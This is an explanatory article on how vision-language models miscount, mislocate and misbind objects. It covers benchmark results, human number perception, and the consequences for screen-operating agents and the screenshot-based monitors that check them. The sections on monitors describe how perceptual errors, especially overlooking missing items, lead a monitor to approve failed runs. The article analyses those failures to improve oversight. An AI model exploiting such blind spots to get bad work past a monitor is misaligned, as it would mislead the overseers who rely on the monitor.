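# Errors of vision-language models in counting, spatial relations and feature binding, and what they mean for oversight

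## What must a model see correctly to watch or work on a screen?

A vision-language model is a program that takes images and text as input and answers in text. It can caption a photograph, read a street sign or explain a chart. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models are vision-language models. Developers also use them to operate computers. The model receives a screenshot and replies with the next click.

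Vision-language models can describe a crowded picture fluently and still miscount the objects in it, put one object on the wrong side of another, or give an object its neighbour's colour. The companies that make them acknowledge some of these errors. Anthropic's *Vision*, a guide for developers, describes object counts and locations as approximate. OpenAI also describes counts as approximate and says its models struggle with precise positions, such as those of pieces on a chessboard. Such errors hardly matter in a holiday caption, but they matter more when a model is about to delete a file or confirm that another program deleted the right one.

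### How a model turns an image into an answer

The textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) splits a typical vision-language model into three parts: a visual encoder, a language model, and a connection that lets the language model use the encoder's output. An image passes through them in four steps.

First, software cuts the image into a grid of square patches. Claude's patches measure 28 by 28 pixels, so on recent versions a screenshot of 1920 by 1080 pixels becomes 69 columns and 39 rows, or 2,691 patches. OpenAI's recent models use patches of 32 by 32 pixels. Neither company publishes much about the later stages, so the rest of this description relies on open models.

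Next, the encoder turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers. It processes all the patches together using attention, which mixes weighted information from the other patches into each patch's vector. After many layers of mixing, the vector for a patch of red pixels can also carry information about the flag those pixels belong to. Encoders are small by the standards of the field. For its experiments, *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) copies the design of the encoder in the Chinese model Kimi K3, an encoder with 27 layers and about 0.4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes an open model in which an encoder of roughly that size feeds a language model with 235 billion parameters.

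A connecting layer then converts the encoder's vectors into the format that the language model uses for tokens, which are words or parts of words. In Qwen3-VL this layer also merges each two-by-two block of neighbouring vectors into one, so the language model receives a quarter as many. The language model then handles image vectors and text in the same way. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) says that in the previous Qwen generation, the patch vectors join the context, the sequence the language model processes, like any other token.

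Last, the language model writes the answer one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, $p(t_i \mid v, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$, where $v$ stands for the visual tokens and $t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}$ for the question and the answer so far. It picks a likely token, appends it and repeats. The standard design has no separate part for counting, so the model produces the answer "three" to a question about flags the same way it produces any other word.

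It has no map of the picture either. As Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reading Images Like Texts*, point out, the encoder receives the patches as one long row, read off line by line. In the screenshot above, the patch directly beneath another comes 69 places after it. The model therefore needs extra information about position. Some encoders add a learned vector for each place in the grid. Others use rotary position embedding, which rotates parts of each patch's vector by angles that depend on its column and row. In the smallest version that Li and colleagues work through, the attention score between a patch at column $m_1$, row $m_2$ and another at column $n_1$, row $n_2$ is the real part of

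$$q_X \bar{k}_X\, e^{i(m_1-n_1)\theta} + q_Y \bar{k}_Y\, e^{i(m_2-n_2)\theta},$$

where the $q$'s and $k$'s are complex numbers computed from the contents of the two patches and $\theta$ is a constant. Position enters only through the differences between columns and between rows. With this method no patch has a fixed label for its place, and a relation such as "left of" has to emerge from the way the vectors of two objects interact.

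Some newer models drop the encoder and pass lightly processed patches straight to the language model. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) names Gemma 4 12B Unified as one of them. *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026) concludes that a pretrained encoder mainly supplies information about layout, which models without one have to acquire during training. Models need this information to interpret a screen.

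### Counting, spatial relations and feature binding

Counting means saying how many objects of a given kind an image contains, for example that a list shows three red flags. It is harder than it sounds. According to *Visual Structures Helps Visual Reasoning* (2025), a model must single out each object, attach the right features to it, and count it once; when the attaching fails, the model can leave objects out, count them twice or put them in the wrong class. (People recognise up to about four items at a glance, which psychologists call subitizing, and estimate larger numbers with a spread that grows in proportion to the number, the Weber fraction.)

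A spatial relation is where one thing is relative to another, so it depends on the reference point. For example, the same delete icon is to the right of the file name and to the left of the scroll bar. To operate a screen, a model must locate things more precisely, because a click needs a position in pixels.

Feature binding means matching each colour, shape, label and position to the right object. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and Webb, 2025) illustrates it with two pictures, one of a red square and a blue circle, the other of a blue square and a red circle. The pictures contain the same colours and shapes and differ only in how these are paired. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a binding error, in which a model reports a blue circle in a picture that contains a blue square and a red circle. Psychologists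 call this mistaken combination of features from two objects an illusory conjunction.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, make the idea exact. They describe a scene by two lists of ones and zeros. The feature code $F$ records which features occur anywhere in the scene, and the object code $O$ records which combinations of features occur as objects. Knowing $O$ gives you $F$, but knowing $F$ does not give you $O$. The binding information in a model's internal representation $Z$ is then the amount by which $Z$ reduces the uncertainty about the object code,

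$$I(O;Z) = H(O) - H(O \mid Z),$$

measured in bits. Researchers estimate such quantities by training small classifiers on a model's internal activations, the simplest kind being the linear probe.

Counting, spatial reasoning and feature binding overlap. Counting the red-flagged drafts in a list requires binding each flag to its draft, and Huang and colleagues note that location often distinguishes two objects that are otherwise alike.

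### The screen agent and the monitor

A screen agent is a model that operates software by reading screenshots and issuing clicks, drags and keystrokes. OpenAI's *Computer use* describes a setup in which the model inspects a screenshot and returns an action, which the developer's code carries out. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* calls this repeated exchange the agent loop. The loop runs until the model decides that the task is complete, so the agent also judges its own work.

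*TACTILE* (Liu, Zhong and Shi, 2026) divides each round of the loop into four steps: observe the screen, ground the intention, act, and verify the result. Grounding means tying a word or an answer to the part of the image that makes it true, here the word "delete" to one particular icon. They add that a screenshot can show the word "Send" without showing whether the button is enabled, or what change on the screen would prove that the click worked.

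The agent gives its click as text, usually a pair of coordinates. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* explains that these are measured in pixels from the top left corner of the image as the model processes it, which may be smaller than the screen. Older Claude models process a 1920 by 1080 screenshot at no more than 1456 by 819, so the developer's code must multiply each coordinate by about 1.32. Without this step, a click meant for a point 396 pixels down the screen lands at 300, even if the model located its target correctly. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* treats click accuracy as the foundation of computer use, since an agent can't fill in a form if its click misses the field.

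A monitor is a model that inspects another system's behaviour and reports whether it was correct or safe. The monitors discussed here work from screenshots. They have to identify what is on the screen and what is missing, which mark belongs to which entry, and which part of the window each entry is in. A monitor that gets any of these wrong can report a failed task as complete. Monitors don't need pixel coordinates, because they don't click anything.

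### A constructed example: nine files, two deletions

In an invented example, a program shows nine files, one per row, with a delete icon at the right end of each row. A user tells a screen agent to delete the two drafts with red flags.

| Row | Flag | File | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | Agenda | final |
| 2 | blue | Budget | draft |
| 3 | red | Contract | draft |
| 4 | red | Diagram | final |
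| 5 | none | Estimate | draft |
| 6 | blue | Forecast | final |
| 7 | red | Guidelines | draft |
| 8 | none | Handbook | final |
| 9 | none | Invoice | final |

The files to delete are Contract and Guidelines. To find them, the agent must count three red flags, match each to its row, and notice that Diagram is a final version. It must then click the icon to the right of Contract and take a new screenshot, because deleting Contract moves Guidelines up to row 6. After the second deletion, a monitor receives a screenshot of the list and must confirm that the right seven files remain.

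Suppose the agent overlooks the red flag in row 7 and counts only two. That matches the two drafts the user mentioned, so the agent has no reason to check the status column. It deletes Contract and Diagram, which removes a finished document and leaves Guidelines in place.

A binding error can cause harm even when the count is right. The agent finds all three red flags but swaps the flags of rows 2 and 3, so it wrongly identifies Budget as a red-flagged draft, an illusory conjunction. It clicks accurately and deletes Budget and Guidelines.

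A spatial error can make the agent delete the wrong file even when it has chosen the right one. The agent chooses Contract but returns a point one row too low, which deletes Diagram. This is called a grounding error. If the rows are 40 pixels high, an error of just over 20 pixels is enough to move a click from the middle of one row into the next, and that is less than the width of one Claude patch.

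The monitor can make the same mistakes. Suppose the program responds slowly and the agent clicks twice on the icon in row 3. The first click removes Contract, Diagram moves up into its place, and the second click removes Diagram. The agent then deletes Guidelines correctly. Six files remain, none of them a red-flagged draft. A monitor that miscounts them as seven approves the run.

In the run where the agent deleted Budget instead of Contract, seven files remain, as they should. The list still contains red flags, blue flags, drafts and final versions, so apart from the names, the feature code is the same as after a correct run. The failure shows only in the object code, which still includes a red-flagged draft. A monitor that reads Contract's status from the row below takes it for a final version and approves the run. The monitor could compare names with an earlier screenshot, but it would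 first have to bind flags to files in that screenshot.

A spatial error could occur if the program also showed recently deleted files in a second list, to the right of the main one. After the misplaced click, Diagram would be in the right-hand list and Contract in the left. A monitor that thought Contract was in the right-hand list would approve this run too.

### How to score the answers

Exact-match accuracy is the share of questions on which the model's answer equals the correct one. Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj (2025), in *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination*, list it among the usual measures for tests of multimodal reasoning. It gives no credit for a close answer, so if the correct count is seven, six and sixty both score zero. This is the right standard for the file list, since one file too few is a failure.

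Models do not always give the same answer twice, so it matters how many attempts a score allows. Pass@1 is the share of questions answered correctly on a single attempt. Pass^k, which *τ-bench* (2024) proposed for agents that deal with customers, is the share answered correctly on all of k attempts. It is easy to confuse with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. As k grows, pass@k can only rise or stay level and pass^k can only fall or stay level; at k = 1 they are the same number. If an agent succeeds in $c$ of $n$ runs of a task, the estimate of pass^k for that task is

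$$\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

the fraction of all groups of k runs that contain no failure. Eight successes in ten give a pass@1 of 80 percent and a pass^2 of 28/45, about 62 percent.

*AgentWorld* (2026) applies the formula to the same eight successes in ten runs with k = 8 and gets 2.2 percent, which it presents as the chance that eight users in a row are well served. Ten runs are too few to support that reading. An agent with a true success rate of 80 percent would succeed eight times in a row with probability 0.8^8, or about 17 percent. The formula is right on average over many repetitions, but an estimate from a single small sample can be far off. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) makes a similar distinction for pass@k, between subsets of runs already observed and future attempts.

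The central measure for monitors is the false pass, a monitor's approval of a run that people marked as failed. Papers usually call it a false positive. Its rate should be calculated as a share of the failed runs, because overall accuracy can hide it. If an agent attempts the file task 100 times and people mark 20 of the runs as failed, a monitor that approves all 80 good runs and 5 of the failed ones is 95% accurate but has a false-pass rate of 25%.

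## How well do current models count objects?

On everyday photographs, the best models of late 2026 give the exact count about nine times in ten. Experiments, mostly on older or smaller models, show that they do worse when a picture is crowded, when they must count one kind of object among several, when objects hide one another, and when a familiar thing has an unfamiliar number of parts. The last case matters most for monitoring, because a monitor must notice when something is not as it should be.

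### BlindTest and CountBench

In 2024 the leading models failed at counting tasks that a small child can do. *Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024) introduced BlindTest, a set of seven tasks inspired by eye tests. In five of them the model counts line crossings, overlapping circles or pentagons, nested squares, the rows and columns of a grid, or the coloured routes between two stations on a simplified subway map. In the other two it has to tell whether two circles touch or overlap, or which letter of a word has a red oval around it. The tasks require almost no knowledge of the world, so a model gains little from what it has read.

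Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The four models averaged 58.07% accuracy, where guessing would give 24% and the researchers expected people to score 100%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with 77.84%.

All four models counted five overlapping circles correctly at least 83% of the time. With six circles, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell to 70% and the others' to 38% or less, with Gemini 1.5 Pro dropping from 100% to zero. When Gemini miscounted a drawing with more than five circles, it answered "five" 99.74% of the time. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues attribute this to the Olympic logo, which has five rings. Every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet did poorly even with five pentagons, which have no such logo, so the models probably got some of the five-circle drawings right without counting.

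The grids in BlindTest are its closest match to a list on a screen. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the right numbers of rows and columns for 59.84% of empty grids and 88.68% of grids with a word in every cell. The models were also worse at counting rows than columns, which is a disadvantage when checking a list of files, where each file is a row.

The best newer models score close to the maximum on this test. OpenAI's *Thinking with images* (2025) reported a record score for o3 and o4-mini, which can crop and enlarge parts of an image while they reason, but acknowledged that the models still make basic perceptual mistakes. In 2026 Qwen, Alibaba's model team, reported scores of 96.9% for its Qwen3.5-27B, 85.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 75.8% for GPT-5 mini.

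CountBench, an older set of images that each show two to ten objects, also no longer separates strong models from stronger ones. In February 2026, Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.5* reported scores of 97.3% for Gemini 3 Pro, 97.2% for Qwen3.5-397B, 94.1% for Kimi K2.5, 91.9% for GPT-5.2 and 90.6% for Claude Opus 4.5. The much smaller Qwen3.5-27B scores 97.8%, according to Qwen. All these figures come from a developer that tested its own models alongside its rivals', so the general level is more trustworthy than the gaps between companies.

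### The level in November 2026

Roboflow's *Object Counting Benchmark*, with scores updated on November 19, 2026, is harder. It uses photographs of things a business might want to count. For example, models must count the workers standing or kneeling on the steel grid in a construction pit (eight), the intact capsules left in a blister pack (22), and the screws in the one bin with a certain label (six).

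Claude Fable 5.2 scores 92.8% at high reasoning effort, and Gemini 4 Neon scores 92.3% at low reasoning effort. GPT-6.2 Sol scores 90.1% at high effort and 88.3% at low. Most models score much lower. Of the 114 combinations of model and effort, 72 score between 50% and 80%, and the weakest scores 14.4%.

Fable 5.2 leads Gemini 4 Neon by a single answer. Scores from individual runs move in steps of about 1.35 points, which implies that the test has about 74 images. Roboflow runs each model three times, so 92.8% corresponds to 206 correct answers out of 222, and 92.3% to 205. A different set of 74 photographs could easily move either score by several points (the usual 95% margin is about six). The test is good evidence that the best models score around 90%, but it doesn't reliably rank them.

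Roboflow sells computer-vision tools, so it has a commercial interest in this field. It uses another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, to grade each answer against the true count. Roboflow also publishes a strict score, which accepts an answer only if it contains exactly one whole number and that number is correct. Each of the two leading models gets the same percentage under both methods, but a lower-ranked model gets 79.3% from Gemini and 35.1% under the strict rule. Roboflow attributes such gaps to wordy answers.

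A model that counts correctly 92.8% of the time will often make at least one error in a job that needs many counts. For example, a monitor with that accuracy would count correctly in all of ten screenshots about 47% of the time ($0.928^{10}$), if its errors were independent. Screenshots may be easier or harder to count than construction sites.

### Crowded, mixed and hidden objects

Photographs differ in many ways at once, so it is rarely clear from them why a model miscounted. For more control, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2025) used simple drawings in VLMCountBench, the test they present in *Your Vision-Language Model Can't Even Count to 20*. The drawings contain only triangles, squares and circles, outlined in black on a white background. All the shapes are the same size and none overlap. Each image has 1 to 20 of each kind of shape it includes, and the model must give a separate count for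 each kind. The test has 200 questions with one kind of shape, 200 with two and 200 with three.

The best of eight models, Qwen2.5 72B, got 60% of the counts right with one kind of shape, 56% with two and 45% with three. Gemini 2.5 Flash dropped from 58% to 30%, and GPT-4o from 44% to 23%. Guo and colleagues describe counting a single kind as reliable, which seems too strong when the best score was 60%. The errors were usually small, though: Qwen2.5 was off by 4% on average with one kind of shape and by 7% with three.

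Guo and colleagues score each count separately, so a model's score does not fall just because it has three numbers to get right instead of one. However, an image with three kinds of shape also contains roughly 30 shapes on average instead of 10, on a canvas of the same size. Either crowding or mixing shapes could therefore explain the drop, and the design cannot separate the two.

In *Assessing the Visual Enumeration Abilities of Specialized Counting Architectures and Vision-Language Models*, Hou, Mi and colleagues (2025) at the University of Padova compared four general models with three systems built only for counting. They used FSC-147, a standard collection of photographs, and SolidCount, their own set of computer-generated scenes with 8 to 40 solid objects that barely overlap. The table gives the share of exact counts and the average distance from the true number.

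| System | Photographs: exact | Photographs: average error | Generated scenes: exact | Generated scenes: average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51% | 2.4 | 80% | 0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 21% | 3.4 | 61% | 0.6 |
| GPT-5 | 20% | 3.5 | 21% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 23% | 3.7 | 30% | 1.7 |
| T2ICount (counting only) | 38% | 3.7 | 3% | 67.5 |
| TFOC (counting only) | 14% | 7.8 | 3% | 192 |
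| PseCo (counting only) | 1% | 31.8 | 6% | 254 |

The very large errors in the last column come mostly from scenes with a checkerboard background, where the purpose-built systems counted the squares as objects. The background had little effect on the general models' counts.

The comparison slightly favors the general models. The table shows each of them with the prompt that Hou and colleagues found worked best on separate validation images, but it shows PseCo without similar tuning. With a tuned detection threshold, PseCo's average error falls to 3.7 on the photographs, level with Qwen3-VL, and to 6.3 on the generated scenes, still much worse than all four general models. The best prompt for Gemini told it to locate and label each object before giving a total. Such aids don't help every model. In *Give the Model a Finger* (2026), simple tools let one model count fifty dots exactly but left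 most others no better or worse.

In the Padova scenes, counting was easier when the objects were mixed. Averaged over all prompts, Gemini was right 70% of the time when a scene contained many different solids and 53% of the time when they all had the same shape. Mixed colours also helped. The contrast with VLMCountBench is probably due to the question asked. Hou and colleagues asked for the total number of shapes, so variety could only help a model tell the objects apart. Guo and colleagues asked for the number of each kind, so the model also had to sort the shapes, as it would to count the red flags in a list that also has blue ones.

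In both studies, counting errors grew as scenes contained more objects. On the photographs, Hou and colleagues found that each additional object added between 0.24 and 0.32 to a general model's average error, so twenty more objects would put the answer off by a further five or six. In the tidier generated scenes, each additional object added 0.06 to 0.20.

The effect of occlusion, where one object hides part of another, is harder to measure. Hou and colleagues also tested models on a third collection, FSCD-LVIS, which is full of piled-up fruit, half-hidden umbrellas and cows cut off by the edge of the picture. No system got more than 4% right, but Hou and colleagues doubt many of the official answers because people can't agree on how many objects such pictures contain. The low scores are therefore weak evidence about the models. *Object Counting Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, lists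 tests that handle this better. In one of them, CAPTURe, something covers part of a regular pattern, and the model must work out how many objects the whole pattern contains. A dialog box can similarly cover part of a list on a screen, but then the correct answer may be that the number of items can't be determined.

Models can miscount even very small numbers of objects. In *Counting to Four is still a Chore for VLMs*, Le Dinh Anh, Irawan and Vo (2026) made CountingTricks, a set of simple drawings that vary in how the shapes are laid out relative to a model's image patches, along with prompts meant to mislead. They found that expectations from text had more influence in the later layers of the language model, and they attribute the miscounts partly to the language model underusing visual evidence. *Can Vision-Language Models Count?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about open models, which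 can direct attention to the right objects and still miscount them when other cues compete.

### When the usual number is wrong

A model that has learned that dogs have four legs can answer a question about a dog's legs without counting. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, tested how often this happens. They first showed five models 66 ordinary pictures of familiar subjects, and all five answered every question correctly. They then altered such pictures to make the well-known answer wrong, and asked neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

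The alterations cover seven subjects. There are 91 animals with an extra leg, car and shoe logos with changed elements (such as an Adidas-like logo with four stripes), and flags that have gained or lost a star or stripe. Chessboards have one piece missing or replaced, and boards for games such as Go and Sudoku have an extra or missing row or column. The sixth subject is optical illusions, some redrawn so that the textbook answer is false. In the seventh, a grid of dots or tally marks follows a regular pattern except in one cell, and the question is about that cell.

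Vo and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. They recorded how often the models were right and how often they gave the answer that would normally be right, which for the grids is the number that the surrounding cells suggest.

| Subject | Correct | Usual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | 2% | 94% |
| Logos | 6% | 93% |
| Flags | 9% | 89% |
| Chess pieces | 26% | 68% |
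| Game boards | 2% | 93% |
| Optical illusions | 51% | 49% |
| Patterned grids | 22% | 43% |
| Average | 17.05% | 75.70% |

About 91% of the wrong answers repeated the usual answer. The average accuracy of 17.05% if anything overstates how well the models count, because it includes the illusions, where guessing yes or no is right half the time. Accuracy on the six counting subjects alone is about 11%.

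The models' errors cluster on one number, whereas they should be spread over several if the models were simply bad at counting legs and stripes. Vo and colleagues also removed the background from each picture, or changed it so that the subject was harder to recognise. Average accuracy rose from 17% to 38%, and the share of usual answers fell from 76% to 35%. So recognising the subject seems to trigger much of the error. Asking the models to double-check their answers, or to rely only on the image, barely helped.

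Some of the pictures are also hard because the altered detail is small or thin, such as a logo on a photographed car or a bird's leg. People working under a time limit scored from about 45% to about 96%, so not every alteration is obvious.

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) dealt with that objection and tested newer models. It used 554 pairs of pictures, one normal and one altered, such as a giraffe with five heads or a car with six wheels. The parts to count were in plain view and mostly few in number. People chose the right number from four options for 98.9% of the normal pictures and 97.5% of the altered ones, though these figures are based on majority votes among 25 people per picture, which hide individual mistakes. The 16 models averaged 91.6% on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. When they were wrong about an altered picture, they gave the usual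 number 77% of the time.

The best of the 16 models, Gemma 4 31B, scored 64.6% on the altered pictures. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest score on normal pictures, 96.9%, but scored only 47.5% on altered ones. Qwen3.5-27B, which comes close to a perfect score on CountBench, was also among the 16 and failed more than a third of the questions about altered pictures. Alzahrani and colleagues normally switched the models' reasoning off. Switching it on in four open models raised accuracy by 3.8 points, and warning the models that some pictures had been altered raised the average of all 16 by 4.3 points. They did not test the models that lead Roboflow's list, so the size of the effect in those models is unknown.

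When Alzahrani and colleagues removed a part, such as one of four legs, the models still gave the usual number 64% to 67% of the time. When the researchers added a part, the models did so only 22% to 36% of the time.

This pattern of errors is bad for a monitor because most runs it checks end normally, with a list of the expected length or a form with its usual fields filled in. A model that recognises the screen and reports what such screens normally contain will be right about all of those runs and wrong about the failed ones. Its false-pass rate could be close to 100% even if its overall accuracy looked excellent. The accidental double click in the nine-file example left one file too few, and models overlook missing items most.

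The patterned grids are more like a screen than the animals are, and there the models were misled by expectations from the rest of the picture rather than from memory. When they miscounted the odd cell, 56% of their answers matched the pattern around it. A settings page with twenty ticked boxes and one empty one has a similar structure. When Vo and colleagues added the subject's name to the altered picture, accuracy fell by another 2 to 6 points. A monitor usually receives text that could also create expectations, since the task description indicates what the result should be.

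None of these experiments used real software, so they don't show how often a monitor would approve a bad run. They do suggest testing monitors on screens where one expected item is missing, as well as on typical ones. Asking the monitor how sure it is will probably not catch the errors. *Object Counting Across Modalities* cites a study in which models were consistently overconfident in their counts.

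## Do models judge number the way people do?

Since the 1870s, psychologists have studied the errors people make when they count at a glance, and they can predict them fairly well. People recognise up to about four objects almost without error, and their estimates of larger numbers are roughly right. The evidence so far suggests that a model used as a monitor would also count a few objects dependably, but not that its counts of larger numbers would be close. The better small open models are right about 95% of the time with one to four objects, but with dozens they probably do worse than a person who glances.

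### Up to four at a glance

In 1871 the economist William Stanley Jevons published an experiment on himself. He threw black beans towards a shallow round box on a black tray, so that an unpredictable number landed inside. He estimated the number as soon as the beans came to rest, and then counted them (Shawcross, 2015, *Jevons’es Data*). Over more than 1,000 throws, he was always right when the box held four beans or fewer, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Human Brain Perceives Small Numbers Better* (2023).

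With five beans, Jevons was wrong 5% of the time. With six, he answered "six" on 120 throws, "seven" on 20 and "five" on 7. He described his average error, in beans, with the formula $0.116 \times (n - 4.5)$, where $n$ is the true number. This gives 0.17 for six beans, close to the 0.18 in his data, and 1.1 for fourteen.

In 1949, Kaufman and three colleagues coined the word "subitizing" for the sudden grasp of a small number. They studied what they called the direct reporting of number, in which a person sees a group of things too briefly to count them and answers with a numeral, such as 10, 23 or 250.

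Response times show a similar break. Each extra item adds 40 to 100 milliseconds in small groups and 250 to 350 milliseconds in larger ones, according to Trick and Pylyshyn's *Why are small and large numbers enumerated differently?* (1994). In *Spatial attention and subitizing*, the same two psychologists reasoned that every extra item should take the same extra time if people found each item, marked it and added one to a running total.

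They explain the break with a small set of mental pointers, called FINSTs, which vision can attach to several objects at once before a person attends to any of them. For up to about four objects, the pointers give the number directly. Two findings support this. People can't subitize when they have to attend to each object to see how its features go together, and telling them in advance where to look affects counting times more than subitizing times. On this account, nobody could subitize the red-flagged drafts in a list of files, even if there were only two, because each one requires matching a flag to a status.

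Later experiments complicate the claim that subitizing comes before attention. People became much less accurate at judging small numbers when they had to do a demanding second task at the same time.

### Larger numbers and Weber's law

For larger numbers, the standard deviation of a person's estimates is roughly

$$\sigma = wN,$$

where $N$ is the true number and $w$ is the Weber fraction. With $w = 0.15$ and 50 dots, the standard deviation is 7.5. If the estimates follow a bell curve centred on 50, the person answers exactly 50 only about 5% of the time, but comes within ten dots more than 80% of the time. For four dots, the same formula gives a standard deviation of 0.6 and a wrong answer 40% of the time. Jevons never got four wrong, so Weber's law with a single $w$ can't explain subitizing.

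The law also holds when there is no picture. Whalen, Gallistel and Gelman (1999), in *Nonverbal Counting in Humans*, asked adults to press a key a target number of times, always an odd number from 7 to 25, too fast to count the presses. The average number of presses and the spread around that average both grew in proportion to the target. People's estimates of the number of flashes in a rapid, irregular sequence followed the same pattern.

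Burr and Ross (2008), in *A Visual Sense of Number*, showed that people can adapt to number, as they can to colour or motion. Their subjects looked for 30 seconds at a fixed point with a patch of 400 dots off to one side. They then saw a test patch in the same place as the 400 dots, followed by a patch of 30 dots elsewhere, and said which had more. After adaptation, the test patch needed about 100 dots to look as numerous as the 30. Adapting to a few dots made later patches look more numerous. The study had only four subjects, including the two researchers, but other laboratories have since repeated the result many times.

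The Weber fraction in these comparisons was about 28% without adaptation and 26% with it. Both patches add noise to a comparison, so 28% corresponds to a $w$ of about 0.2 for a single estimate.

Because the noise is random, even a tiny difference in number shifts people's answers slightly toward the correct one. In *Successful Discrimination of Tiny Numerical Differences*, more than 400 adults could tell 50 dots from 51 at better than chance after a brief look. With $w = 0.15$, the formula predicts they would be right about 54% of the time.

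### One system or two?

A single system could produce these results, although they look like the work of two, one exact and one approximate. In 2020 two psychologists at Berkeley showed mathematically that one system would produce both patterns if it could take in only a limited amount of information.

Their argument starts from how often people need each number. Small numbers come up much more often than large ones, with roughly $P(n) \propto 1/n^2$, so people need to recognise seven about 1/49 as often as one. Rarer numbers take more information to identify. With these frequencies, identifying exactly three objects takes 3.9 bits, four takes 4.7 and ten takes 7.4.

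Let $Q(k \mid n)$ be the probability that a person registers $n$ objects as $k$. The ideal system minimises the average squared error,

$$\sum_n P(n) \sum_k Q(k \mid n)\,(n-k)^2,$$

subject to a limit for every $n$:

$$D_{KL}\big[Q(\cdot \mid n)\,\|\,P\big] \le \min(B, Rt).$$

The left side measures, in bits, how far a look at the scene moves the person from their prior expectations. $B$ is the person's total capacity, $R$ the rate at which information comes in and $t$ the viewing time. The solution is

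$$Q(k \mid n) \propto P(k)\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{P(n)}{\lambda_n}(n-k)^2\right),$$

where $\lambda_n$ takes whatever value satisfies the limit. For small numbers the limit leaves room for a nearly exact answer. For larger ones, the exponential is a bell curve whose standard deviation grows as $1/\sqrt{P(n)}$, and therefore in proportion to $n$, which is Weber's law. The factor $P(k)$ pulls estimates towards the smaller, commoner numbers, most strongly when little information gets through.

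The psychologists tested this online by flashing 1 to 15 dots to four groups of 100 people. Three groups saw the dots for between 40 and 640 milliseconds, and the fourth saw them at different contrasts. The best fit for the first group was a capacity of 4.2 bits, enough to subitize about four objects, and a $w$ of 0.17 for larger numbers. Individual capacities ranged from 2.8 bits, enough for two objects, to 5.7 bits, enough for five and nearly six. At the shortest exposures, people made errors even with small numbers and underestimated large ones, as the theory predicts. The underestimation had disappeared once exposures reached about 160 milliseconds.

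Before the analysis, the researchers dropped the ten least accurate people from each group, which probably raised the estimated capacity. The experiment removes the main reason for assuming that the brain has two systems, but it doesn't prove that there is only one. Cordes, Gelman and colleagues, in *Variability Signatures Distinguish Verbal from Nonverbal Counting*, had already found evidence against a sharp divide. When people tried to press a key a target number of times without counting, the relative spread in their number of presses was the same for targets of 2 to 5 as for larger ones. This doesn't settle the question for vision, because pressing a key is a different task from seeing dots.

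### Counting one by one

People can avoid most of these errors by counting. In *The Child's Understanding of Number* (1978), Rochel Gelman and C. R. Gallistel describe what counting requires. A person who counts gives each object exactly one number word, uses the words in a fixed order, and takes the last word as the total. The procedure works for any collection of things, and it doesn't matter which object comes first.

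As the number of objects rises, counting errors grow more slowly than estimation errors. If each step carries the same small chance $p$ of skipping an object or counting it twice, the standard deviation of the total for $N$ objects is about $\sqrt{pN}$. With $p$ at 1%, the standard deviation is 0.7 for 50 objects, less than a tenth of the 7.5 for an estimate made at a glance. Cordes and colleagues confirmed the difference by asking people to press a key a target number of times. The spread in the number of presses grew in proportion to the target when people said "the" at every press, which kept them from counting, and roughly with the square root of the target when they counted aloud.

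This gives a rough test for any system that reports numbers. If the system estimates as people do, its relative error should stay level as the number of objects rises, but if it counts, its relative error should fall.

Researchers have also tested models against the standards psychologists use for children. Testolin, Hou and Zorzi found in *Visual Enumeration Remains Challenging for Multimodal Generative AI* (2024) that early models such as ViLT and BLIP-2 were at most "one-knowers", reliable only with a single object, like children under three. GPT-4V named 73.9% of the numbers correctly and the first Gemini 70.6%. *Give the Model a Finger* uses the counting principles to diagnose errors in newer models, which mark the objects as they count. The marks can show that a model pointed imprecisely or lost track, or that its total depended on the order in which it counted the objects.

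### NumerosityVLM

The most detailed comparison with human number perception is NumerosityVLM, a test that Fu, Li and colleagues designed around the psychology of number (*Numerosity VLM*, August 2026). Its 10,800 computer-made images show apples, butterflies or human figures that never overlap, on a white square 1,024 pixels wide. Each image contains 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 11, 18, 29, 46, 74 or 100 objects. Six conditions separate the number of objects from their size, density and appearance, with 50 images for every combination of number, kind of object and condition.

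Fu and colleagues asked seven open models how many objects each image contained and had them choose the answer from a list. Qwen3-VL-8B answered correctly most often, at 84.0%, followed by Qwen3-VL-4B (77.7%), InternVL3-8B (77.2%) and LLaVA-OneVision (71.3%). The other three, LLaVA-1.5, CLIP and InternVL3-1B, scored between 16% and 27% and tended to give the same few answers whatever the image showed. The largest of the seven have about 8 billion parameters, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the leading models of late 2026 would do.

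When Qwen3-VL-8B was wrong, its answer was off by 31% on average, but the test format left little room for smaller errors. Guessing would score 8.34%, or one in twelve, so the options were evidently the twelve numbers in the test. For an image of 46 objects, the nearest wrong options are 29, which is 37% too low, and 74, which is 61% too high. Most of Qwen's errors were therefore probably one option away from the correct answer.

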